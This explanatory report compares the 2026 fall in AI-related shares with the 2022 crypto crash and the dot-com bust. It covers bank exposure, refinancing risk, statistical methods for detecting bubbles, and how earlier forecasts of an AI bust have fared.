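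Signature Bank in New York was about ten times as large, and crypto firms provided only around a fifth of its deposits. Customers withdrew about 20% of its deposits in a few hours on 10 March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Regulators closed it two days later and protected all depositors. Most of Signature's deposits were above the limit for deposit insurance, so customers of every kind had a reason to leave, and crypto was only part of the cause. The bank's failure cost the US deposit insurance fund roughly $2.5 billion.

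Banks are linked to AI more through their loans than their deposits. The largest US banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, private credit funds and utilities involved in the boom, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Much of that should be safe, because Microsoft and the electricity companies are unlikely to default. A 5% loss would be about $50 billion, a little less than JPMorgan Chase alone earned in 2025, and the banks could absorb it over a year or two. A 20% loss would be much more serious, but it would happen only if trouble spread well beyond firms like CoreWeave.

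Shareholders would probably lose far more than lenders. Gita Gopinath, formerly the International Monetary Fund's second-in-command, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost US households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. The households alone would lose about ten times what crypto owners lost in 2022. She thought the loss of wealth would make Americans spend less, which would lower US growth by about two percentage points.

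The IMF examined a milder case in January 2026, estimating that a moderate fall in AI shares, with tighter financial conditions, would lower global growth by 0.4 percentage points. Vicky Redwood's forecast for the United States was also mild, mainly because it assumes a much smaller fall in share prices than Gopinath's estimate does. The S&P 500 lost almost half its value after the dot-com boom, and a fall that large can cause a recession even without hidden debt.

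Lenders' losses could make a moderate fall in AI valuations worse. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI's financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said trouble in one area was more likely to spread to others. It also found that spillovers between markets had been limited so far, even though expectations of AI earnings had swung repeatedly and government bond yields had risen. This is somewhat reassuring, but no large AI borrower defaulted during those swings.

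AI-related borrowing is now so large that even investors with no interest in AI are lending to it, such as pension funds that buy the whole bond market and so own a good deal of AI debt. The Bank of England expected the hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Fed's comparable share is higher, at 31%, probably because it includes other AI borrowers and leaves out banks' bonds.

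### A squeeze is likelier than a run

A refinancing squeeze is much more likely than a crypto-style run. AI's main lenders have to wait for repayment, its shareholders can sell only to other investors, and the largest borrowers have other businesses. In a squeeze, new loans become more expensive or unavailable as old loans and contractual payments fall due. OpenAI and CoreWeave are the most exposed because both need new money to carry out their plans. Smaller developers and cloud firms might fail first, which would make their lenders less willing to finance the rest.

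Funding showed some early signs of tightening in late 2026, with investors becoming choosier but still putting money into AI. OpenAI cut its fundraising target, investors were trying to leave private credit funds, and companies with low credit ratings had to pay a slightly higher premium over the US government's borrowing rate. But the premium for companies with good ratings had hardly changed, and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion.

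A faster collapse would become more plausible if AI companies started funding data centres with debt due in weeks, such as commercial paper. Hedge funds are a more immediate danger to share prices. Their borrowing was at its highest since the Fed's records began in 2013, and their lenders can ask for more collateral overnight. That could force the funds to sell and make AI shares drop within days, but the data centres' loans would still not be due for years.

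The best evidence of a funding squeeze would come from new loans. If CoreWeave had to pay 13% to borrow against chips when it had recently paid 9%, or if developers began asking lenders to extend construction loans because they couldn't refinance, trouble would be close even with revenue still rising. The hourly rent for older Nvidia chips would show whether the collateral was losing value faster than borrowers were repaying their loans. Anthropic's filings will show each quarter how much its customers have committed to buy. OpenAI's suppliers will have to disclose any large contract it cancels, and may do so before any payment is missed.

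## How the 2026 fall in AI shares compares with 2022

Large AI companies were still repaying their lenders in early December 2026, but their shareholders had already lost a lot of money. AI shares have no standard index, so analysts often use the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies. It includes Nvidia but not Oracle, Microsoft or Anthropic.

The chip index set its record on 22 June 2026, after doubling in less than six months. By 30 November it was 35.5% below that record, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). It was still 33% higher than at the start of January, but anyone who had bought at the peak needed a 55% gain to break even.

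### From June to December

Doubts about AI's returns were in the news before the peak. On 6 June, Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reported that a survey of 951 large companies by the consultancy Bain had found AI was saving them much less than they had projected. Most still planned to spend more. Sam Altman called the question of whether the spending would show up in revenue "the most fair criticism" of the moment.

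The chip index peaked two weeks later and fell 20.6% in July. 樊 reports that by 9 July, 69% of the technology companies in the S&P 500 were more than 20% below their highs of the past year. Samsung had just announced a 19-fold rise in profit, but Morningstar analyst William Kerwin thought some investors had hoped for more.

Chip shares then recovered much of the loss. At the end of September the chip index was within 14% of its record, and the S&P 500 and Nvidia both peaked on 6 October. The next fall began within days. The chip index dropped for eight trading days in a row, its longest losing streak since 2008 (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row*, 2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips for AI, had just announced 41% revenue growth (24/7 Wall St., *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level*, 2026).

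On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 had its best day in three months the day before.

A week later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive amid a scandal. On 20 November the S&P 500 lost another 3.7%, its seventh daily loss in a row. That left the index more than 10% below its October record, which investors call a correction. Nvidia fell 14% that day after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining its accounting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026).

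The following Monday Huang unexpectedly returned to Nvidia, and shares jumped. They gave up much of that gain over the next two days, then rose again. The S&P 500 finished its best week in more than a year on 27 November, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). It was still heading for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

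Nvidia ended November down 25%, at $152.55. It has about 24 billion shares, so the fall of $52 a share reduced its market value by about $1.25 trillion in one month. That is more than half of what all of crypto lost in a year. Marvell, which makes networking chips for data centres, fell 26%, while Broadcom fell less than 1%.

On 4 December Nvidia fell another 7.8%, after the news site Semafor reported that the company was likely to miss that day's deadline for its quarterly filing. *The Wall Street Journal* had also reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target. Oracle, which depends heavily on OpenAI, dropped to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

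### What the reports blame

Almost every account mentions interest rates. The ten-year US government bond yield was about 5%, and on 4 December traders saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its main rate the following week. Higher rates make distant profits worth less today and data centres more expensive to finance. *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that SpaceX had to raise the yield on a $32 billion debt sale to 8.3%. But bond yields fell on both 20 November and 4 December, as investors moved into government bonds, so a new rise in yields didn't cause the falls in AI shares on those days. Expensive borrowing may still have lowered AI share prices over several months.

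Politics may also have contributed to the fall. Democrats did well in the midterm elections of 3 November, and *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the sell-off on 5 November to voters' support for limits on data centres. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because investors knew most of the results on 4 November and shares rose strongly that day. Later in the month, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, and investors worried about tighter limits on chip exports.

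Nvidia's own troubles clearly moved its shares, which fell on news of the SEC's inquiry and rose when Huang came back. But those troubles can't explain the chip index's 15% fall in October, before the scandal broke. Marvell's shares also fell slightly further than Nvidia's in November, even though Marvell hadn't lost its chief executive.

There is fairly direct evidence that the report on OpenAI's revenue hurt share prices. SoftBank, a Japanese company with a large stake in OpenAI, was up 15% in Tokyo on 4 December but finished that session down 7%, a reversal that Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) attributes partly to the report. Wider doubt about whether AI spending will pay off is the only cause that appears throughout the period from June to December. That doubt was just as reasonable in early June, when chip shares were still climbing, so it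 doesn't explain why investors started selling when they did.

### The comparison with 2000

In *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (22 November 2026), *Wall Street Journal* columnist James Mackintosh compares seven technology companies that were already prominent in the dot-com years. He gives how far each company's shares had fallen from their high by the end of 2000, and how far they had fallen from their 2026 high when he wrote.

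| Company | Fall by the end of 2000 | Fall by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average is 52% for 2000 and 51% for 2026. Mackintosh concluded that, from these figures alone, it would be hard to call one a burst bubble and not the other.

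The averages depend on which companies are included. All seven survived the dot-com bust, so the list leaves out the firms that did worst after 2000. It also leaves out Anthropic, which had been trading for only two days, and the four largest hyperscalers. Averages for the largest AI companies of 2026 could be different.

The end of 2000 was also early in the dot-com bust. The Nasdaq Composite had lost about half its value by then, and it kept falling until October 2002, when it was 78% below its peak. If 2026 is repeating 2000, most of the wait for the bottom and much of the loss are still ahead for AI shareholders. A recession in 2001 helped cause the later Nasdaq losses. Mackintosh considers the recession the big difference so far, since none had followed the AI sell-off.

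### The three falls side by side

| | Crypto, 2021–22 | Technology shares, 2000–02 | AI shares, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the market | About 75% | 78% (Nasdaq Composite) | 35.5% (chip index, to 30 November) |
| Time from the peak | 12 months | 31 months | 5 months so far |
| Leading names | Bitcoin 78%, LUNA almost 100% | Ciena 98% | Oracle 60%, Nvidia 48% (to late November) |
| Large failures | Three Arrows, Celsius, Voyager, FTX, BlockFi, Genesis | Global Crossing, WorldCom | None reported by 5 December |
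| New funding | Crypto venture funding fell by about two thirds in 2023 | US venture funding fell by about 80% in two years | Venture funding dipped in the third quarter; Anthropic raised $81 billion in November |
| Effect on other assets | Small outside crypto, though two US banks closed | The S&P 500 lost almost half; recession in 2001 | The S&P 500 was down 12% in late November; Asian markets fell sharply |

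The 2026 fall is less than half as deep as the crypto and dot-com falls, but it has also lasted much less time. Five months after their peaks, Bitcoin was down about 40% and the Nasdaq, in 2000, was down between 20% and 25%. Both eventually lost 78%. The chip index's 35.5% fall is between those two early losses, so it has been fast enough to become as bad as either. To match crypto's 75% fall, the index would have to lose another 61% from its level at the end of November. It may not, since Nvidia recovered from a deeper fall in 2022 than the one it had suffered by late November 2026.

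The lack of failures so far offers limited reassurance, because in both earlier cases they came well after prices peaked. TerraUSD collapsed six months after Bitcoin's peak, and FTX failed a year after it. The telecoms company Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, almost two years after the Nasdaq peaked. *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past* (Sharp, 2026) points out that only 221 days before the bankruptcy, the company had raised another $1 billion and described its network as "fully funded". People still use much of the fibre-optic cable it laid across 27 countries, but its shareholders got nothing.

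Spending on equipment is a clearer difference from the dot-com bust. 凤凰网科技 says American investment in communications equipment rose from about $62 billion in 1996 to $135 billion in 2000, then shrank for several quarters. By contrast, the four largest hyperscalers were still rapidly increasing capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. Some investors expect that to change. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners said shares were adjusting to "slowing data center buildouts" and "reduced funding sources", according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026).

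The fall in AI shares has hurt national stock markets more where chipmakers make up more of the market. On 20 November Taiwan's main index finished its worst week since October 1997. South Korea's fell more than 5% on several days in November and December, including 6.2% on 25 November, when Samsung lost almost 10% and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix lost 11%. London's main index rose slightly that day. Bitcoin also fell during these weeks, but partly for reasons unrelated to AI.

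### The evidence against a bust

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they started trading on 19 November, in the middle of the sell-off. They reached $115.10 that day, closed 17% above the offer price, and fell to $88.91 the next day. On 24 November they dropped below $83 for the first time, according to the Associated Press's *AI stocks drag Wall Street lower, S&P 500 slumps 2.6%* (2026). On 4 December, as Nvidia was falling again, they briefly reached their highest price since the listing. *Fortune* put them about 45% above the offer price that day, which would make the company worth more than $2 trillion.

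Investors who had given up on AI wouldn't pay that. Buyers seem to be choosing between AI companies, and they may prefer Anthropic partly because it is growing while OpenAI's sales have stalled. In the summer of 2022, crypto investors also moved from weak firms to ones that looked strong, including FTX. The comparison is imperfect, because unlike FTX, Anthropic publishes its accounts and doesn't hold customers' savings.

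Its share price is also weaker evidence than the valuation makes it seem. The listing raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.41 trillion, so less than 6% of the shares were sold. Early investors and staff usually can't sell for some months after a listing, and the price could be quite different once they can.

Most other American shares have held up well. The technology analyst Luke Lango wrote on 20 November that money was "leaving tech, not the market". Healthcare shares gained 24% between late April and late November. An hour before trading closed on 4 December, the S&P 500 was down 1.5% even though more of its stocks were up than down, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The supermarket company Kroger and the cosmetics chain Ulta Beauty rose after raising their profit forecasts.

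This is good evidence that the trouble hasn't spread, but it doesn't show that AI will be spared. Mackintosh notes that utilities and makers of everyday goods both rose more than 40% in 2000, while technology shares were collapsing. The S&P 500 still later lost almost half its value.

The industry's strong profits are also weaker evidence than they appear. In the quarter to October 2000, Cisco's sales were 66% higher than a year earlier, but its shares had already fallen about 30%. Two quarters later, its sales were shrinking. TSMC's growth and Samsung's profits show that customers were buying many chips in 2026, but they had planned those purchases months earlier.

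Chris Larkin of the brokerage E*Trade said that only five of the last 15 corrections in the S&P 500 had turned into bear markets, which are falls of 20% or more. That record is a fair guide to the S&P 500, but the chip index had already fallen by more than 20% in the summer. For AI's suppliers, the question is how long the fall will last.

### What to look for next

AI shares had fallen far enough by December 2026 to meet one condition for a bust, and OpenAI and the weaker borrowers were having more trouble raising money. But no large AI company had failed, and the industry could still raise very large sums. It is too early to know whether prices will stay down.

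Nvidia's quarterly filing should soon show whether the company has to correct its earlier results. A company that tells the SEC it will be late gets five more calendar days, which would give Nvidia until 9 December. The delay will have mattered little if the earlier results stand, but a correction would force investors to reconsider the profits that made the shares look cheap.

The hyperscalers usually announce their results and spending plans in late January, and those plans will probably matter more than anything Nvidia files. If they keep to the roughly $1 trillion that analysts expect them to spend in 2027, chipmakers will have orders to support their profits, and a lasting fall in chipmakers' shares would be harder to justify. A cut would reduce those orders within months, and would be a much better sign of a bust than another bad day for share prices, because prices fell 20% in July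 and then mostly recovered.

The valuation in OpenAI's next funding round will show whether private investors have become as doubtful as public ones. The wider economy also matters because a recession made the dot-com bust much worse. American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although unemployment fell to 4%. One weak month means little, but if several more follow and retailers' and banks' shares fall alongside Nvidia's, the main difference Mackintosh saw between 2026 and 2000 would be gone.

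## Whether a bust can be detected or dated from prices

Bitcoin and AI shares have both risen steeply and then fallen. Researchers have tried the same statistical methods on both markets, hoping to recognise a bubble before it ends. One of these methods also estimates when the bubble will end.

### Testing for explosive growth

Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015) set out the most widely used test in *Testing for multiple bubbles*. Its short name is GSADF, for generalised supremum augmented Dickey–Fuller, and central banks use it to watch for bubbles. The user fits this equation to a stretch of prices:

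Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + γ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + γₖΔyₜ₋ₖ + εₜ

Here y is usually the logarithm of the price, or of the price divided by dividends, and Δyₜ is its latest change. The γ terms allow for momentum from one period to the next, α is a constant, and ε is unpredictable news. If β is zero, the next change doesn't depend on how high the price is, which is roughly how share prices behave most of the time. If β is below zero, high prices tend to fall back. If β is above zero, the price rises faster the higher it gets.

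If β is 0.01 in weekly data and a price is rising by 0.5% a week, the price will be rising by about 1.2% a week once it has doubled, because its logarithm is then 0.69 higher. Once it has quadrupled, it will be rising by 1.9% a week. A price that climbs at a steady 1% a week also gets very high eventually, but its β is zero because its growth never speeds up.

A bubble should produce this acceleration. Someone who knowingly pays more than an asset is worth expects to sell it to someone who will overpay by more. The overpayment therefore has to grow at about the return investors require, which is usually faster than the rest of the price grows. As the overpayment becomes a larger share of the price, the whole price grows faster.

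Fitting the equation once to a long history would miss most bubbles, because the crash cancels out the rise and the price seems to be returning to normal. Phillips and colleagues therefore fit it to every window above a minimum length and keep the strongest evidence that β is above zero. Some windows will look explosive by luck, so they run the same search on simulated random prices and count a result only if its evidence is stronger than in 95% of the simulations. To date a bubble, they repeat the search for each end date and note when the evidence rises above the threshold and when it falls back below. The method picked out the well-known booms and crashes in the S&P 500's history, while older tests found far fewer.

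Cheung, Roca and Su applied the test to bitcoin in *Crypto-currency bubbles* (2015), using prices from Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange. They found several short bubbles and three large ones between 2011 and 2013 that lasted 66 to 106 days. After the last of these, bitcoin lost more than 80% of its value. The test was right about the price path but could not show what bitcoin would be worth later. Even at its low in December 2026, bitcoin cost more than 30 times as much as at the top of the 2013 bubble.

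*Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) tested the Nasdaq and seven large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) from January 2017 to January 2025. It found bubbles in the index and all seven stocks. In the period from December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, it found them in all but Apple. Most of the growth was only slightly faster than a random walk would produce, though Nvidia and Tesla had accelerated more clearly between 2017 and 2021.

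Nvidia's fall in 2022 supports the test. But anyone who sold on the later signal, at the beginning of the second bubble, missed a tenfold gain, even after the recent fall. Nvidia's shares cost about $15 at the end of 2022, adjusted for a later split, and $152.55 at the end of November 2026.

### When a new technology looks like a bubble

*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test can't distinguish a bubble from a useful new technology. Suppose a technology will bring a company an extra $100 in ten years, and investors require 9% a year. The $100 is worth about $42 today, $46 next year and $50 the year after. This value grows by 9% a year, the rate a bubble would need, although nobody is speculating.

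Chen and colleagues simulated share prices in a world with a new technology and no bubbles. A test for bubbles should have raised a false alarm in 5% of the simulations, but it did so in 93% when they used share prices and in 100% when they used the ratio of prices to dividends.

They then tried to remove the effect of technology from real prices. They estimated how prices had moved with productivity, investment in information technology and patents before each boom, subtracted the part these could explain, and tested the rest. For the dot-com years, the ordinary test gave a brief signal in May 1996 and another from November 1999 to March 2000. After the adjustment, the test gave a signal only from December 1999 to March 2000. It is debatable whether the 1996 signal was a false alarm, because the Nasdaq Composite went on to quadruple but fell to slightly below its May 1996 level in October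 2002.

The adjusted test found no explosive growth in the index for AI between 2020 and 2025. However, if companies build too many data centres because their share prices are high, the method counts the building as real technological progress and subtracts part of the bubble. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say their result limits how much speculation there could have been without ruling it out. Their data also end before the chip index doubled in 2026. They still found signs of explosive growth in two individual companies, Tesla and Apple. Apple was the one company in which Basele and colleagues had found no sign of a bubble during the ChatGPT period, so the results depend heavily on the choice of method and dates.

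### A model with an end date

The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues have a more ambitious method, which they call the log-periodic power law singularity model, or LPPLS. It describes the price p at time t during a bubble:

ln p(t) = A + (t_c − t)ᵐ × [B + C cos(ω ln(t_c − t)) + D sin(ω ln(t_c − t))]

The *critical time*, t_c, is when the acceleration would become infinite. B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1. Without the cosine and sine terms, the price grows at a rate of −Bm(t_c − t)ᵐ⁻¹, which rises without limit as t approaches t_c. If m is 0.5, the price climbs twice as fast with 25 days left as with 100, and ten times as fast with one day left. No market can sustain that acceleration. The cosine and sine terms add waves of optimism and fear that get shorter as t_c approaches. If ω is about 9, each wave lasts half as long as the one before.

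In theory, the bubble is most likely to end at the critical time and can't last beyond it. Bad news can end it sooner, and the model can't predict that news.

Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bitcoin Bubbles Predictable?*, combined this model with an estimate of bitcoin's value based on its number of users. They started from Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value rises with the square of its number of users, but found that a power of 1.69 fitted bitcoin's history up to February 2018 better. They estimated that bitcoin was worth $22–44 billion, while the market valued it at $170 billion. They expected "many months of volatile sideways bitcoin prices."

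Instead, the price fell by more than half by December. Their valuation was more accurate than their price forecast. They had projected that bitcoin would be worth $39–77 billion in total at the end of 2018, and it finished the year at about $65 billion.

The valuation has since stopped working. One of their formulas puts bitcoin's total value at about 0.05 times the square of the number of addresses active each day. To justify the record price of October 2025, bitcoin would have needed about 7 million active addresses, but it has seldom had much more than a million. A million would justify only $2,500 a coin. Bitcoin may have been hugely overpriced for years, or active addresses may no longer measure its use, since funds and exchanges now hold coins for millions of customers. Either way, someone waiting for the price to return to this estimate would have missed the whole recovery after 2022.

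### How well the dates held up

The published version of the paper, *Are Bitcoin bubbles predictable?* (2019), gives the best evidence for the model's dates. Wheatley and colleagues went back through the year before bitcoin's peak on 17 December 2017 and repeatedly estimated the critical time, each time using only earlier prices. The estimates bracketed the true date fairly consistently and gave a strong warning about two weeks before it. But the researchers ran this test knowing that the bubble had already burst.

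They also tested the model on four bubbles, using only the first 95% or 97.5% of each. In this table, 1 is the actual peak, so 0.97 means the model predicted the peak too early by 3% of the bubble's length.

| Peak of the bubble | Estimate from the first 95% | Estimate from the first 97.5% |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| April 2013 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| November 2013 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| December 2017 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
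| Average miss | 1.75% | 4.25% |
| Average miss from always answering "now" | 5% | 2.5% |

All of these estimates come from near the end of a bubble, when any forecast of a quick end would be nearly right, so their accuracy is less impressive than it looks. With 95% of the data, the model beat a forecaster who always says the bubble is ending now, but with 97.5% it did worse. Its defenders could reply that the critical time is only the latest possible end, so a late estimate isn't strictly wrong. This reading makes the model harder to refute, but less useful to someone deciding when to sell.

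The paper acknowledges that the model can raise false alarms and miss crashes, but gives no rate for either because there have been so few large bubbles. Even a low rate of false alarms would matter, because peaks are rare. Gerlach, Demos and Sornette (2019), in *Dissection of Bitcoin's multiscale bubble history from January 2012 to February 2018*, counted three major peaks in about 320 weeks. Suppose a model raised the alarm in 90% of the weeks that fell within two weeks before a peak, and in 5% of all other weeks. It would give about five correct alarms and 16 false ones. Bitcoin's price rose more than a thousandfold over those years, so selling on a false alarm could have been very costly.

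Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, applied GSADF and a version of the log-periodic model to AI, along with measures of valuation, investor mood and spending. In June 2026, the month chip shares peaked, they called AI "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". That description is probably fair, but it would also have been reasonable if chip shares had doubled again.

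### What happened after industries doubled

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that bubbles exist in any useful sense, because nobody has shown that they can predict when one will end. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tested this using every US industry whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. It also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from earlier falls, and found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012.

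They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from a peak within the next two years. Of the 40 industries, 21 crashed and 19 didn't. The chance of a crash depended strongly on how far prices had risen:

| Rise over two years, in total and relative to the market | US industries that crashed | Foreign sectors that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Average for all industries and dates | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
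| At least 100% | 53% of 40 | 50% of 107 |
| At least 150% | 80% of 15 | 67% of 51 |

This is much better evidence than a list of famous bubbles, because it includes the booms that didn't end in a crash. But even if all 40 US cases were independent, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%. They aren't independent, since software, computer hardware and two other industries all doubled in the same dot-com boom.

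Fama was right about average returns. Over the next two years, the industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the others gained 46%, so the 40 together returned about zero. An investor who sold every industry that had doubled would have avoided the crashes but missed the gains, and would have come out ahead only by the interest on their cash. Selling after a 150% rise looked better, because those industries then trailed the market by about 10% over two years, but with 15 cases that could be luck.

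Selling early could be costly even when a crash was coming. In the 21 industries that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked. Shares in precious-metals companies rose another 107% in the late 1970s. A short seller who sold at $100 would have been down $30 at the average peak, and might have had to close the bet before it paid off. CEIBS's *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?* cites the fund manager Julian Robertson, who foresaw the end of the dot-com boom but closed his fund just before the bubble burst.

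The time between the signal and the peak also varied widely. In nine of the 21 cases, prices peaked within three months of the signal, and the industry lost an average of 41% in the first year. In the other 12, it gained an average of 22% that year. A crash forecast judged after 12 months would have looked wrong in this second group, even though all 21 industries crashed within two years.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that crashes were more common when prices had become more volatile, companies were issuing a lot of new shares, newer firms had risen more than older ones, or most of the gain had come suddenly. In the US cases, fast sales growth did not help distinguish the booms that crashed from those that survived, so Nvidia's growing sales alone were little evidence against a crash.

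The chip index isn't one of the industries in the study, but it more than doubled in the two years before its June 2026 peak, with much of the gain coming at the end. An investor who knew this research had reason to put the chance of a crash at about 50% or higher. By 30 November the index was 35.5% below its peak, and a further 7% fall from that level would make the decline count as a crash.

Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, drew up a shorter list of ten stock market bubbles since 1900. According to *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* (Ren and Reinicke, 2026), these bubbles lasted just over two and a half years on average, and prices rose 244% from low to peak. At the end of 2025, the AI rally had already outlasted the average bubble by reaching three years, but the Nasdaq-100 had gained only 130% and would have had to rise another 50% to match the average gain.

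Hartnett's list contains only bubbles, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a boom is to become one. He warned investors not to leave, because prices usually rise fastest in the last part of a bubble, and he was right about the following six months. Someone who sold chip shares at the end of 2025 because the rally was old would have done better to hold them, even after the autumn's losses.

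### 170 years of financial journalism

News coverage may also give warning of a bubble. Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge studied whether journalists notice bubbles in time. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they used a language model to read about 796,000 articles from *The Economist* and found about 468,000 that substantively discussed financial markets. The model scored these for signs of speculation, and the researchers compared the scores with the dates of known bubbles. The comparison covered 22 bubbles in ten countries from 1843 to 2013, according to *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (Techkoll, 2026).

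Journalists worried constantly. Roush (2026), in *Business journalists and bubbles*, quotes a *Financial Times* account of the study, which says the articles implied an average 20% chance of a major collapse within six months, and never less than 12%. The true frequency was 5.7%, according to 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). The researchers therefore used an index of when journalists were more worried than usual. It picked up 74% of bubble periods and reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months by 11%.

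For September 2026, the index gave a 97% probability that AI shares were in a bubble, compared with 94% before the dot-com crash. The 97% figure received most of the attention, but it came from only one of the study's three models. Techkoll reports that the other two gave about 40%. The gap suggests that the result depends heavily on how the researchers weighted the articles.

A 97% chance that there is a bubble does not mean a 97% chance of a crash soon. London Business School did not distinguish between the two in its own article on the study, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026). The economist Robert Shiller warned about high US share prices in December 1996, and they doubled before they fell. The phrase "AI bubble" appeared in more than 12,000 news stories in November 2025, about as many as in the previous ten months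 combined, but the steepest rise in chip shares came after that.

The study was in the news only in November, after shares had dropped, although its September reading would have been well timed for the S&P 500's peak on 6 October. Hindsight could also affect the historical results, because a language model trained on accounts of the dot-com crash may rate an article from 1999 as more ominous than readers did at the time.

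Other research suggests that the press may not warn of a bust very often. Evidence Investor cites work by Robin Greenwood and Christian Stolborg, who studied individual stocks that soared and then collapsed, and found that fewer than 10% of articles used words like "bubble" or "overvalued". Both findings could be true, since journalists may worry about the market in general while writing favorably about a company whose shares have risen sharply.

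### Detecting growth, estimating risk and naming a date

Researchers are good at detecting that a price is rising at an accelerating rate. The GSADF test does this in real time and with a clear statistical standard. It is much harder to establish whether the acceleration comes from speculation, particularly when a new technology really is raising profits. It is harder still for bitcoin, which has no profits to compare with its price.

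Investors can estimate the risk of a crash, but only roughly. When an industry's stock prices doubled relative to the market, the chance of a crash rose from about one in seven to about one in two. Many industries kept rising, so those odds are a poor reason to sell everything, though they are a good reason not to buy with borrowed money.

Nobody has shown that they can reliably date a bust from prices. The log-periodic model's best result is a warning two weeks before one bitcoin peak, in a test its supporters ran after the peak. Financial accounts can sometimes give a better idea of the timing, as those of Terra's lending program Anchor did in April 2022. LUNA's price reached a record that month, with no sign of the coming collapse.

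## How forecasts of an AI bust have fared

Several critics have put dates on an AI bust, and the earliest dates have passed. The journalist Ed Zitron first called AI a bubble in the spring of 2024, in *Bubble Trouble*. He feared that AI companies would run out of good text to train on, so their next models would barely improve and few businesses would pay for them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would then own expensive data centres that earned too little, and investors would turn against those companies. He gave no probabilities and said he hoped he was wrong.

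In April 2024, Gerard reported that Zitron expected the boom to last three more quarters, until around the start of 2025. Gerard thought there was enough money to keep it going for about two years. Castor and Gerard repeated the two-year estimate later in 2024, but added that people in the industry expected venture funding to last only until about the end of that year.

Private investment in AI instead rose 45% in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025. The two years Gerard gave ended in spring 2026, about two months before chip shares peaked. That timing makes his forecast look better than it was, because he had expected venture money to run out and venture investors were putting in record sums at the time. Nvidia was worth $2.2 trillion when Zitron wrote and about $3.7 trillion at the end of November 2026, even after its fall.

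Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, set the shortest deadline. In August 2024 he sent *WIRED* an essay predicting that the bubble would collapse in 2025. Within days he wrote in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* that he had got the year wrong and that the collapse would be "days or weeks from now, not months". He also wrote there that a collapse was likely before the end of 2024. He asked readers to trust him because his predictions about chatbots' mistakes had held up, but he couldn't infer from those mistakes when investors would stop paying for chatbots.

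In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. The programmer Dan Luu checked these claims against the companies' accounts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. In the first half of 2026, revenue was up 30% from a year earlier at Meta, 23% at Alphabet and 18% at Microsoft. Luu picked the example to show how Zitron reasons, so it isn't a fair sample of his forecasts, but Zitron was clearly wrong. Luu also quotes the writer Timothy B. Lee, who found that Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 revenue counted ten days in March twice and left out other periods. Zitron has been more useful as a reporter, for example when he obtained OpenAI's accounts.

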